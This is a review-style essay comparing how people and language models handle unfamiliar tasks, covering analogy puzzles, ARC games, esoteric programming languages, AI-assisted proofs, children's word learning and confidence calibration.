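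Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then changed the alphabet. If "b" and "u" trade places, for example, part of the alphabet becomes "q r s t b v". The same rule, replacing the last letter with the next one, now turns "q r s t" into "q r s b", but a solver still using the ordinary alphabet answers "q r s u". On the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people scored 75.4% and GPT-4 scored 45.2%. People did about equally well with either kind of alphabet, while the models did much worse with altered ones.

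People's advantage over GPT-4 shrank on harder puzzles, in which the second string also differed from the first in another way, such as running backwards. With three such differences, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%. On puzzles with one difference, people did much worse when symbols replaced the letters. People could therefore reliably apply a rule to new material only when the rule was easy to see.

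In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to an early version of this work, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that GPT-4's difficulty was with counting. To use a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position in a list, which language models were bad at. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to look up positions without being told to, and it did about as well as people.

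This explains much of the trouble with letters, but Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that had little to do with counting. They used three-by-three grids of digits with one digit missing, usually from the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, but it seems to have learned to complete such patterns mostly from the end.

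Current models give a different picture. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,200 puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. In half the puzzles the rule involved adjacent letters, and in the other half it involved letters two places apart:

| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
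| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' work, people had scored 51.5% on the version with letters two places apart, so four of the five models scored higher than they did. Those 97 people had at most ten minutes for the whole experiment, so careful solvers would surely have done better.

All of these puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, and researchers had put puzzles built on it online years earlier, so a high score no longer proves that a model can handle any new alphabet. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because Qwen3.8-27B did well on some types of puzzle but solved only 3% of those that required repairing a sequence with letters two places apart. A better test would use a new alphabet for every puzzle and give people the same puzzles with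 more time to solve them.

### People also depend on content

A well-known problem for the claim that people apply abstract rules comes from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s. He showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, someone must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Typically fewer than one person in ten gets this right. Many turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back.

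People do far better when the same logical problem is about something familiar. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. If they applied the rule "if P then Q" to whatever P and Q stood for, the subject would make no difference.

Language models show the same effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave people and models three kinds of logical problem. Both did better on Wason's task when it had a realistic setting. Both also tended to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion was believable. For example, "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" do not imply that roses are flowers, though the conclusion is true. On the simpler task of judging whether one statement follows from another,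 both were fairly reliable and content made only a modest difference.

Dependence on content alone therefore doesn't show that models lack something people have. The size of the effect could still differ between people and models, and in some models it has been large. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems contained premises that contradicted what it had learned. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the new rules. The models still gave the ordinary arithmetic answers more often than chance would explain, and weaker models did so more often. Neither result includes human scores, and both come from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

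A person who fails Wason's task can usually follow an explanation of why 7 is the right card, and then apply it to a new set of letters. This suggests that people can learn the abstract rule but don't use it unprompted. GPT-4's improvement after 16 worked examples in base 9 suggests something similar about models.

### Learning to combine familiar parts

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) gives a clear example of networks repeating familiar forms. The researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they split the commands randomly between training and testing, the best networks translated over 99% of the new commands correctly. In another experiment, the networks learned "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". They then correctly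 translated only about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) reported a network that did about as well as people on a test of this kind. Twenty-five people saw 14 examples of instructions in an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others stood for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. People then followed new instructions correctly about 81% of the time. The network scored about 82% and made similar mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of one circle.

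The change came from the network's training rather than its design, since it was a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Lake and Baroni trained it on about 100,000 small invented languages, one after another, each with its own word meanings. In each language, it saw a few examples and then had to respond to new instructions. Remembering what any particular word meant was useless, so the network could lower its loss only by getting better at working out meanings from examples. The researchers also put human-like mistakes into some of the training answers, which partly explains why the network's errors resembled people's.

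This result counts against the conclusion many people drew from the 2018 results, that networks cannot generalise compositionally. The 2023 network still got every answer wrong on tests that required longer outputs than any in training. It had learned to combine words in new ways, because its training required that, but not to continue the same process for longer.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

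Programming allows a similar test with much more realistic tasks, because the same problem can be set in any language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short problems in Python and in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and its programs are long strings of punctuation. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the obscure languages, even with the language's documentation and up to five attempts with error messages.

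Three months later, a different setup produced different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and test programs with no limit on the number of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were in both studies. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

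The strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program instead of writing it directly, although nothing in their instructions suggested this. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, but only 29 when the researchers forbade this method. It had solved at most 5 in the earlier study, so freedom to test accounts for part of its improvement, and generating code with Python accounts for most of the rest.

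Human programmers also work this way, using compilers to avoid writing machine code. The result does not fully support either side of the argument. The model could apply the rules of an unfamiliar language well enough to build a translator, which takes more than repeating familiar forms. But it succeeded by turning the unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and it became much less reliable when it could not do so.

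Weaker models couldn't use the strategy when the researchers only described it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when the researchers did the hard part by giving it working Python tools for building translators.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and each puzzle has a different rule.

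These puzzles are easier for people than they once were for models, but not trivial. LeGris and colleagues found that people solved, on average, about 64% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in version 1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) treats their study as a robust human baseline. For version 2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

*ARC-AGI-3* replaced the grids in March 2026 with interactive games whose rules and goals players have to discover. Its score compares a model's actions with people's, so 70% does not mean that a model finished 70% of the games. People could solve all the games at launch, while leading models scored under 1%. Models have since improved very quickly on both versions:

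| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Version 2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2026 | Version 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | Version 3 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | Version 3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | Version 3, OpenAI's setup | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Version 3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
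| November 2026 | Version 3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| November 2026 | Version 3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The figure for o3 comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 99.9% from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports the November scores, including Claude Fable 5.2's.

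The model deserves some credit for the higher scores, though how much is open to dispute. It scored 62.7% without OpenAI's harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Firestone would allow researchers to fit a test to each side. A fitted setup is fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, but unfair if it supplies part of what the test-taker is meant to discover.

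The claim that "people can solve every game" may mean only that at least one person solved each game. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which used other unfamiliar games, people solved 75% of the levels they attempted, ranging from 49% on one game to 93% on another.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tests discovering rules separately from following them. It has 70 games, each of which at least one person beat on a first attempt. Google's Gemini beat 18 of them when it had to work out the rules and 69 when it was told them. Its trouble was in discovering unfamiliar rules rather than applying them, which is almost the reverse of the worry behind the base-9 test.

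### Proofs of open problems

A famous unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to repeat. In November 2026, AI helped to settle two of them.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

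The other, VP ≠ VNP, concerns how much work a calculation needs and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. For a square table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two look almost alike, and the determinant can be computed quickly even for a very large table. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparably quick method using only additions and multiplications.

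These results rule out the simplest version of the view that models only repeat what they have seen, because nobody had written the 17-million-line argument before. The model may have combined known techniques, as human mathematicians also do.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is limited evidence of reliability under unfamiliar conditions. The problem is extraordinarily hard, but it belongs to a field with a vast literature and fixed rules of proof. A learner could be excellent at hard problems of a familiar kind and still make mistakes on an easy task with a slightly unfamiliar rule, such as addition in base 9. People also contributed to the search for the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts, from Alpöge's own description, that he first had Claude work in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved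 to one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proofs also can't show how often models fail, because mathematicians announce the problems they solve and seldom list those on which a model made no progress. Success in mathematics, where feedback is plentiful, does not necessarily carry over to work such as judging research proposals. The best model in *TASTE* did only modestly better than chance at that task.

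### Wider ability or wider training

Scores may have risen because models have become better at handling new problems of any kind, or because developers have extended the training to cover the kinds of problem on which models used to fail. In the second case, those problems are no longer out of distribution.

Keeping test items secret does not decide between these readings, because a model that has practised on a million grid puzzles is familiar with that type of puzzle even if it has never seen the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says that training data had expanded to target the earlier grid puzzles directly, which is one reason the designers moved to games. Specialised preparation can raise scores substantially. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition on version 2 scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Competitors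 built these systems for the puzzles, so their success need not carry over to other tasks.

The scores of under 1% when version 3 appeared also support the second reading, at least for the models of March 2026. If models had learned to handle new problems in general, their scores should not have fallen to almost zero when the format changed. Some decline was to be expected, because the move from grids to games required new skills, such as exploring, but people who had never seen the games could play them.

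GPT-5.4's work in Brainfuck favours the first reading. Developers have little reason to train models on a language with no commercial use, and the model came up with the Python translators during the test. However, the 80 problems were ordinary programming exercises, and building small translators is a common task in Python. The proofs also favour the first reading, within mathematics.

The readings are also less opposed than they look. When Lake and Baroni extended their network's training, it gained the ability to learn new languages of the same general sort. Training on many varied tasks can produce a skill that applies well beyond any of them. The range of that skill still matters, and the network's total failure on longer outputs shows that the limit can be sudden.

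Researchers could find that limit by holding out a whole kind of change from training, not just particular items. They might train one model with interactive games and an otherwise identical one without, then test both on unpublished games. If the model trained without games did nearly as well as the other, its ability to explore must have come from elsewhere, which would strongly support the first reading. If its score fell back to a few per cent, the progress since March would be mostly due to practice on games. Such experiments are expensive with the largest models, and outsiders can't run them because developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

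A cheaper test is to invent new formats and record models' scores before anyone can train on them. One result would be weak evidence, since any format may happen to be hard. If models started below people on each new format and caught up only after a round of training, wider training would explain most of the progress. If models' initial scores kept rising across new formats that were unlike each other, models would be getting better at unfamiliar tasks in general.

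## How much prior knowledge people bring to a new task

People may do well on a new task because they generalise better than networks, or because they have already learned more that is relevant. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by removing the cues that let people use what they know, or by limiting a network to roughly the experience a child has.

### A video game without its usual cues

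For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared how people play a new game with and without familiar visual cues. They gave 40 people a small game with no instructions, in which a robot had to climb past fires and an angry pink creature to reach a princess. People finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another 40 people played a version redrawn so that objects no longer looked like what they were, and took two minutes and 6,500 actions. A program that learned by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the world, needed about 4 million actions for either version.

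The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
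| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | about 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

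Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most general cues mattered most. People expect distinct objects to be worth exploring and things that look alike to behave alike. Knowing what keys and ladders are for also helped, but less. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

This ranking is less certain than it looks, because the two slowest single-cue versions each also included an earlier change. Drawing objects as plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original version, and hiding those blocks among decoys added another 3.4. The textures added 2.9 minutes to the original, and making every platform and ladder different in the textured version added another 2.9. The four cues were therefore closer in importance than the total times make them look.

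The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check, the researchers ran the learning program on similar versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. Three of the four changes made no significant difference to the program. The fourth, which made similar things look different, nearly doubled the number of actions it took, probably because its convolutional network processed matching patterns in the same way. The program therefore also relied on an assumption about similarity, which engineers had built into it.

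People still learned much faster than the program without these cues. At the pace of the first game, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 actions, while the program needed millions for a smaller game. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many people gave up even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. But those players still knew which way things fall, what arrow keys do and that games have goals. The researchers also built a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, and they found it extremely hard, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining gap could therefore come from other prior knowledge, a better way of learning, or both. Its size is also weak evidence about current models, since the program dates from 2018.

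### Continuing a curve beyond the data

Prior knowledge can also be an expectation about shape. Suppose a learner has seen points on the curve $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, and has to guess $y$ at $x = 6$. The data fit any number of continuations. One simple choice is the straight line through the points at $x = 2$ and $x = 3$, where $y$ is 4 and 9:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{9-4}{3-2} = 5, \qquad y(6) \approx 9 + 5 \times (6-3) = 24$$

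The right answer is 36. At $x = 10$, the line gives 44 instead of 100.

People tend to make systematic errors outside the range they were trained on. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students learn how the dose of an invented substance affected arousal, with both amounts shown as bars. The students trained on doses from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, and saw the right answer after each guess. They then guessed the effects of new doses without feedback. Inside the trained range, their guesses were off by an average of 3.2 units on a 250-unit scale, hardly more than at the end of training. Outside it, their guesses continued in the right direction but were systematically off.

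One group learned an arch-shaped relationship, $y = 210 - (x-50)^2/12$. At a dose of 30, the arch has a height of about 177 and a slope of 3.3. A straight line continuing from that point with the same slope reaches about 77 at a dose of 0, where the arch has fallen to about 2. By symmetry, the values at a dose of 100 are the same. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated in both directions, and their guesses at the two extremes averaged 63 and 81, much closer to the straight line than to the arch.

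The best of the four models that DeLosh and colleagues compared stores the training examples and extends a straight line from the nearest ones. Models that learned a single formula did not reproduce the pattern of errors, and one that relied on stored answers alone did not extrapolate far enough. Students varied widely around the average, though. Some reproduced the arch almost exactly, while two never went beyond the answers they had seen in training.

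Many neural networks also extrapolate in straight lines. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network built from such units can only produce straight pieces joined together, so its output must eventually become straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. A straight line fitted the networks' predictions there with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

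They also proved a version of this for extremely wide two-layer networks. Let $f$ be the trained network and $v$ any direction from the origin. As $t$ grows,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h$$

for any step $h > 0$, where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The slope need not be 5 in the example above. A network that matched the curve's slope at $x = 3$, which is 6, would predict 27 at $x = 6$ and still fall well short.

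The two biases agree fairly well when all the learner has is the points. They differ in several other ways:

- Students underestimated even a straight-line relationship outside the trained range. Networks continue straight lines accurately if their training data cover every direction from the origin.
- The networks' bias depends on their design. Those with other kinds of unit continue curves differently, and do well when the unit's shape resembles the curve.
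- A person who recognises the numbers as squares can answer 36.

*Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* reports that people tended to rely on prior knowledge of the subject when they extrapolated, even after learning the trained relationship very well. Engineers can also build knowledge of a problem into a network. Xu and colleagues found that networks for problems such as finding the shortest route extrapolated well to larger maps when their design included the right non-linear steps.

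### The words a child hears and the words a model reads

The difference in experience is easiest to count for language. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million for the average college-age person. Large language models train on trillions. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child hearing 30,000 words a day would need over 800,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train one fairly small model.

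That is about 26,000 times the student's 350 million words, but the ratio exaggerates how inefficient the model is. The model also learns about law, chemistry and much else that few students know. People hear words while seeing what they refer to, whereas a text model gets only the words. A fairer comparison is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test it on what a child can do.

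Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results. A common test measures how often a model rates a grammatical sentence as more probable than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and guessing would give 50%.

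The models did much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and even after training on 50 million words, models hardly beat chance at forming questions. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentence structure much as adults do. The models also have an advantage in this comparison because they usually go through their training text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once, though memory may replay some of it.

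Children learn grammar from less text than these models need. The models therefore haven't shown that learners can do without an inborn grammar, but Bazin and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove people have one. Training the models on ordinary text such as Wikipedia instead of transcripts of speech to children made no consistent difference, so the kind of text doesn't seem to explain why they need more of it.

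### Children learn faster as they learn more

Frank found a further difference in parents' reports of which words their children said, which covered 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age $t$ in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If each word the child heard added the same amount of evidence, $\kappa$ would be 1, and the odds would double between 12 and 24 months. The estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds rise at least 1,500-fold over that year. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

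Frank then trained models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' knowledge of a word grew with $\kappa$ close to 1, so they did not get better at learning words as they learned more.

Some of the children's acceleration may come from improvements in memory and processing speed as they grow up. Some may come from learning to learn, as when a child uses the familiar words in a sentence to work out a new one. Frank's data can't separate these causes. The data also record what children say rather than what they understand, so better control of speech could account for part of the rise.

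### What seeing adds

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of speech recorded in 20 families' homes. With all 2.8 million tokens, the best model scored 67% on simple grammar, but every model scored at chance on everyday knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible. Children presumably learn much of this by watching and handling things, though the models were also trained on far less language than a child hears.

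Adding video doesn't help much by itself. Lin and colleagues trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on the recordings from infants' head cameras, and both performed near chance at linking words to what was in view. The same designs did far better with captioned photographs. Parents often talk about things that are out of view, and the match between words and pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01 for the infants' recordings and 0.92 for the captions. Children still learn words from such scenes, perhaps because they can follow a parent's gaze or point at something and get a reply.

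A different design did much better on vision alone. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of children's recordings, about three months of waking life. The network was given one frame of video and a tenth of the next, and predicted the rest. To find an object's edges, the researchers simulated moving one small patch of it and checked what else the network predicted would move. The network identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and it picked out objects almost as well as systems trained on human labels. It did about as well when trained on 132 hours from one child, even when it processed the recordings only once and roughly in order.

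When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead, the network did substantially worse. Experience on a child's scale can therefore be enough for some visual skills if the learner has a suitable inductive bias. The researchers suggest that evolution could have supplied something similar, a compact set of procedures for learning and using what is seen. This would fit Buckner's view that the genome has no room for detailed knowledge. But they compared the network with other systems, not with children, and it did not learn the names of objects.

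### Learning from a prompt and learning on the job

After its main training, a large model can also learn from very few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and GPT-4 used it for addition in base 9.

Models seem to need more text than people do before they can learn a new task from context. The organisers of the third BabyLM Challenge wanted to test entries through prompts alone, but concluded that models trained on so little data could not do robust in-context learning. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the internal mechanisms it requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 7 to 14 times what a college student has heard. The kind of training also matters, as Lake and Baroni's network showed with invented languages.

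An employee who learns how a client likes reports will usually remember next month, but a model loses what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone. Engineers are trying to make this learning last, mainly by keeping the weights fixed and saving notes or instructions for later prompts, or by continuing to adjust the weights during use.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods for handling new subjects and outdated facts, and finds that none suited every kind of change. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to unreliable feedback. People also learn poorly when feedback is unreliable, as in what Hogarth called wicked environments. Compressing past material saved effort but did little to improve the ability to learn new tasks.

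Saved experience also helps unevenly. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights saved lessons from feedback on their work. With these lessons, the model Mistral Large succeeded in three of four attempts at some tasks where it had previously failed all four, but it still failed every attempt at many others.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) may be the test closest to human learning at work. More than 50 industry experts wrote its 120 series of five assignments, which cover 89 professional roles. In each series, something learned from one assignment is useful in another. Giving the same series to new employees would show whether people gain more from each assignment than agents do. Researchers would also have to compare first attempts, since an agent that starts with a high score has less room to improve.

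### The argument from recently invented skills

Video game players relied so heavily on older knowledge that hiding the visual cues made them take about eleven times as long, even though video games are a recent invention. The evidence therefore doesn't support Sutskever's argument that people's quick learning of mathematics and programming must reflect a better learning method because evolution had no time to prepare them for either.

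Prior knowledge also includes everything a person has learned since birth. A student who starts programming at 18 has heard about 350 million words and has spent years following instructions, counting things and finding out why something doesn't work. If learning makes later learning faster, as it may in young children's vocabulary, this experience helps the student from the first hours of programming. Frank's study covers children only up to age three, so it can't show how large the effect is for an adult.

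Sutskever could still be right that people learn in a better way. Children learn grammar from less text than the BabyLM models, and the players without visual cues still needed far fewer actions than the program. Inborn biases, sight, conversation and a better learning method could each explain part of these advantages. The Stanford video network also makes his preferred explanation, a simple and general bias, more plausible for vision. For programming, nobody has yet compared people with networks that have similar prior knowledge.

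Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made one more game, with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in the empty space around her. All 30 people assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

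## Whether people and models know when they are out of their depth

The players who went straight to the princess presumably did not know they were missing anything. Someone who doubts an answer can check it, ask a colleague or decline to answer, so a mistake is less likely to do harm. Unfamiliar conditions are much more dangerous because confidence does not always fall along with accuracy.

### Measuring whether confidence is justified

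Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call people calibrated if, in the long run, the share of their statements that are true equals the probability they assigned to those statements. For example, 80% of the statements they consider 80% likely should be true. Someone is overconfident if only 70% of those statements are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

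Machine-learning researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a learner's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence. For each bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ answers, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses. She is 90% confident of 60 of them and gets 45 right, and she is 60% confident of the other 40 and gets 30 right. She is right 75% of the time in both bins, so her ECE is

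0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.75 − 0.60| = 0.15.

Her average confidence is 78%, only 3 points above her accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin nearly cancels underconfidence in the other. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports average overconfidence separately from ECE.

If a doctor is right 75% of the time and always says she is 75% confident, her expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which diagnoses to check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a learner is more confident when right than when wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) points out that two models with the same ECE can differ in sensitivity.

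Sensitivity also protects calibration when conditions change. The clinician who moved from a town practice to a referral hospital was right about 87.5% of her patients in town and 65% at the hospital. If she had always stated 87.5% confidence, she would have been calibrated in town and overconfident by 22.5 points at the hospital. If she had stated 90% for patients with the common form and 40% for those with the rare form, she would have been calibrated in both places.

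Calibration is hard to measure in one person. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 20% when the correct probability is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. Such a person can have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

### People's confidence changes less than their accuracy

In typical experiments, people are correct about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, according to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). When they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time, and they have been willing to bet money on those answers.

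People are most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977 using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Lichtenstein and colleagues had earlier compared 16 experiments and sub-experiments, in which people were less confident on harder questions, but not by enough. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

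Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and 75% confident. They may score 70% on a test with unlucky questions and look overconfident, or 80% on a lucky one and look underconfident, although their judgement hasn't changed. The ends of the confidence scale cause a similar problem, because someone who is certain can only err downwards when reporting their confidence as a number. When Juslin and colleagues corrected the results of earlier studies for these two problems, the effect nearly disappeared.

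Luck with the questions can't explain every case. A 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases to diagnose, two easier and two harder (Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes the design). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, the results were:

| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
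| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

If a confidence rating of 7.2 out of 10 means a 72% chance of being right, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, which made them less likely to discover their mistakes. But physicians sought more help with the harder cases, which suggests they noticed some of the difficulty.

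The study used only two harder cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. It therefore shows how poorly confidence can match accuracy, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The harder cases were also not necessarily less familiar.

Practice with good feedback seems to improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that weather forecasters, who typically had years of experience giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained.

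Knowing a subject does not always help people recognize when they are wrong about it. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each part and were no better calibrated on psychology. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts.

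### Claiming to know things that do not exist

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested whether people recognise the limits of their knowledge by asking how well they knew various terms, some of which the researchers had invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more of the invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves good at biology overclaimed knowledge of biology.

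The link between feeling expert and claiming to know fictitious terms held even after the researchers warned people that some terms were made up, so the claims don't seem to have been mere showing off. In another experiment, summarised in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), people who took an easy geography quiz felt more expert and claimed to know more nonexistent places than people who took a difficult one. The quiz changed their opinion of themselves without teaching them much geography, so feeling expert probably caused some of the overclaiming.

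*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, separated what people knew from what they thought they knew. True experts overclaimed less and self-perceived experts more, so the earlier results don't show that real experts overclaim more. A person who knows most of the real terms in a field may well find an invented one odd, whereas someone who only feels knowledgeable has less to compare it with.

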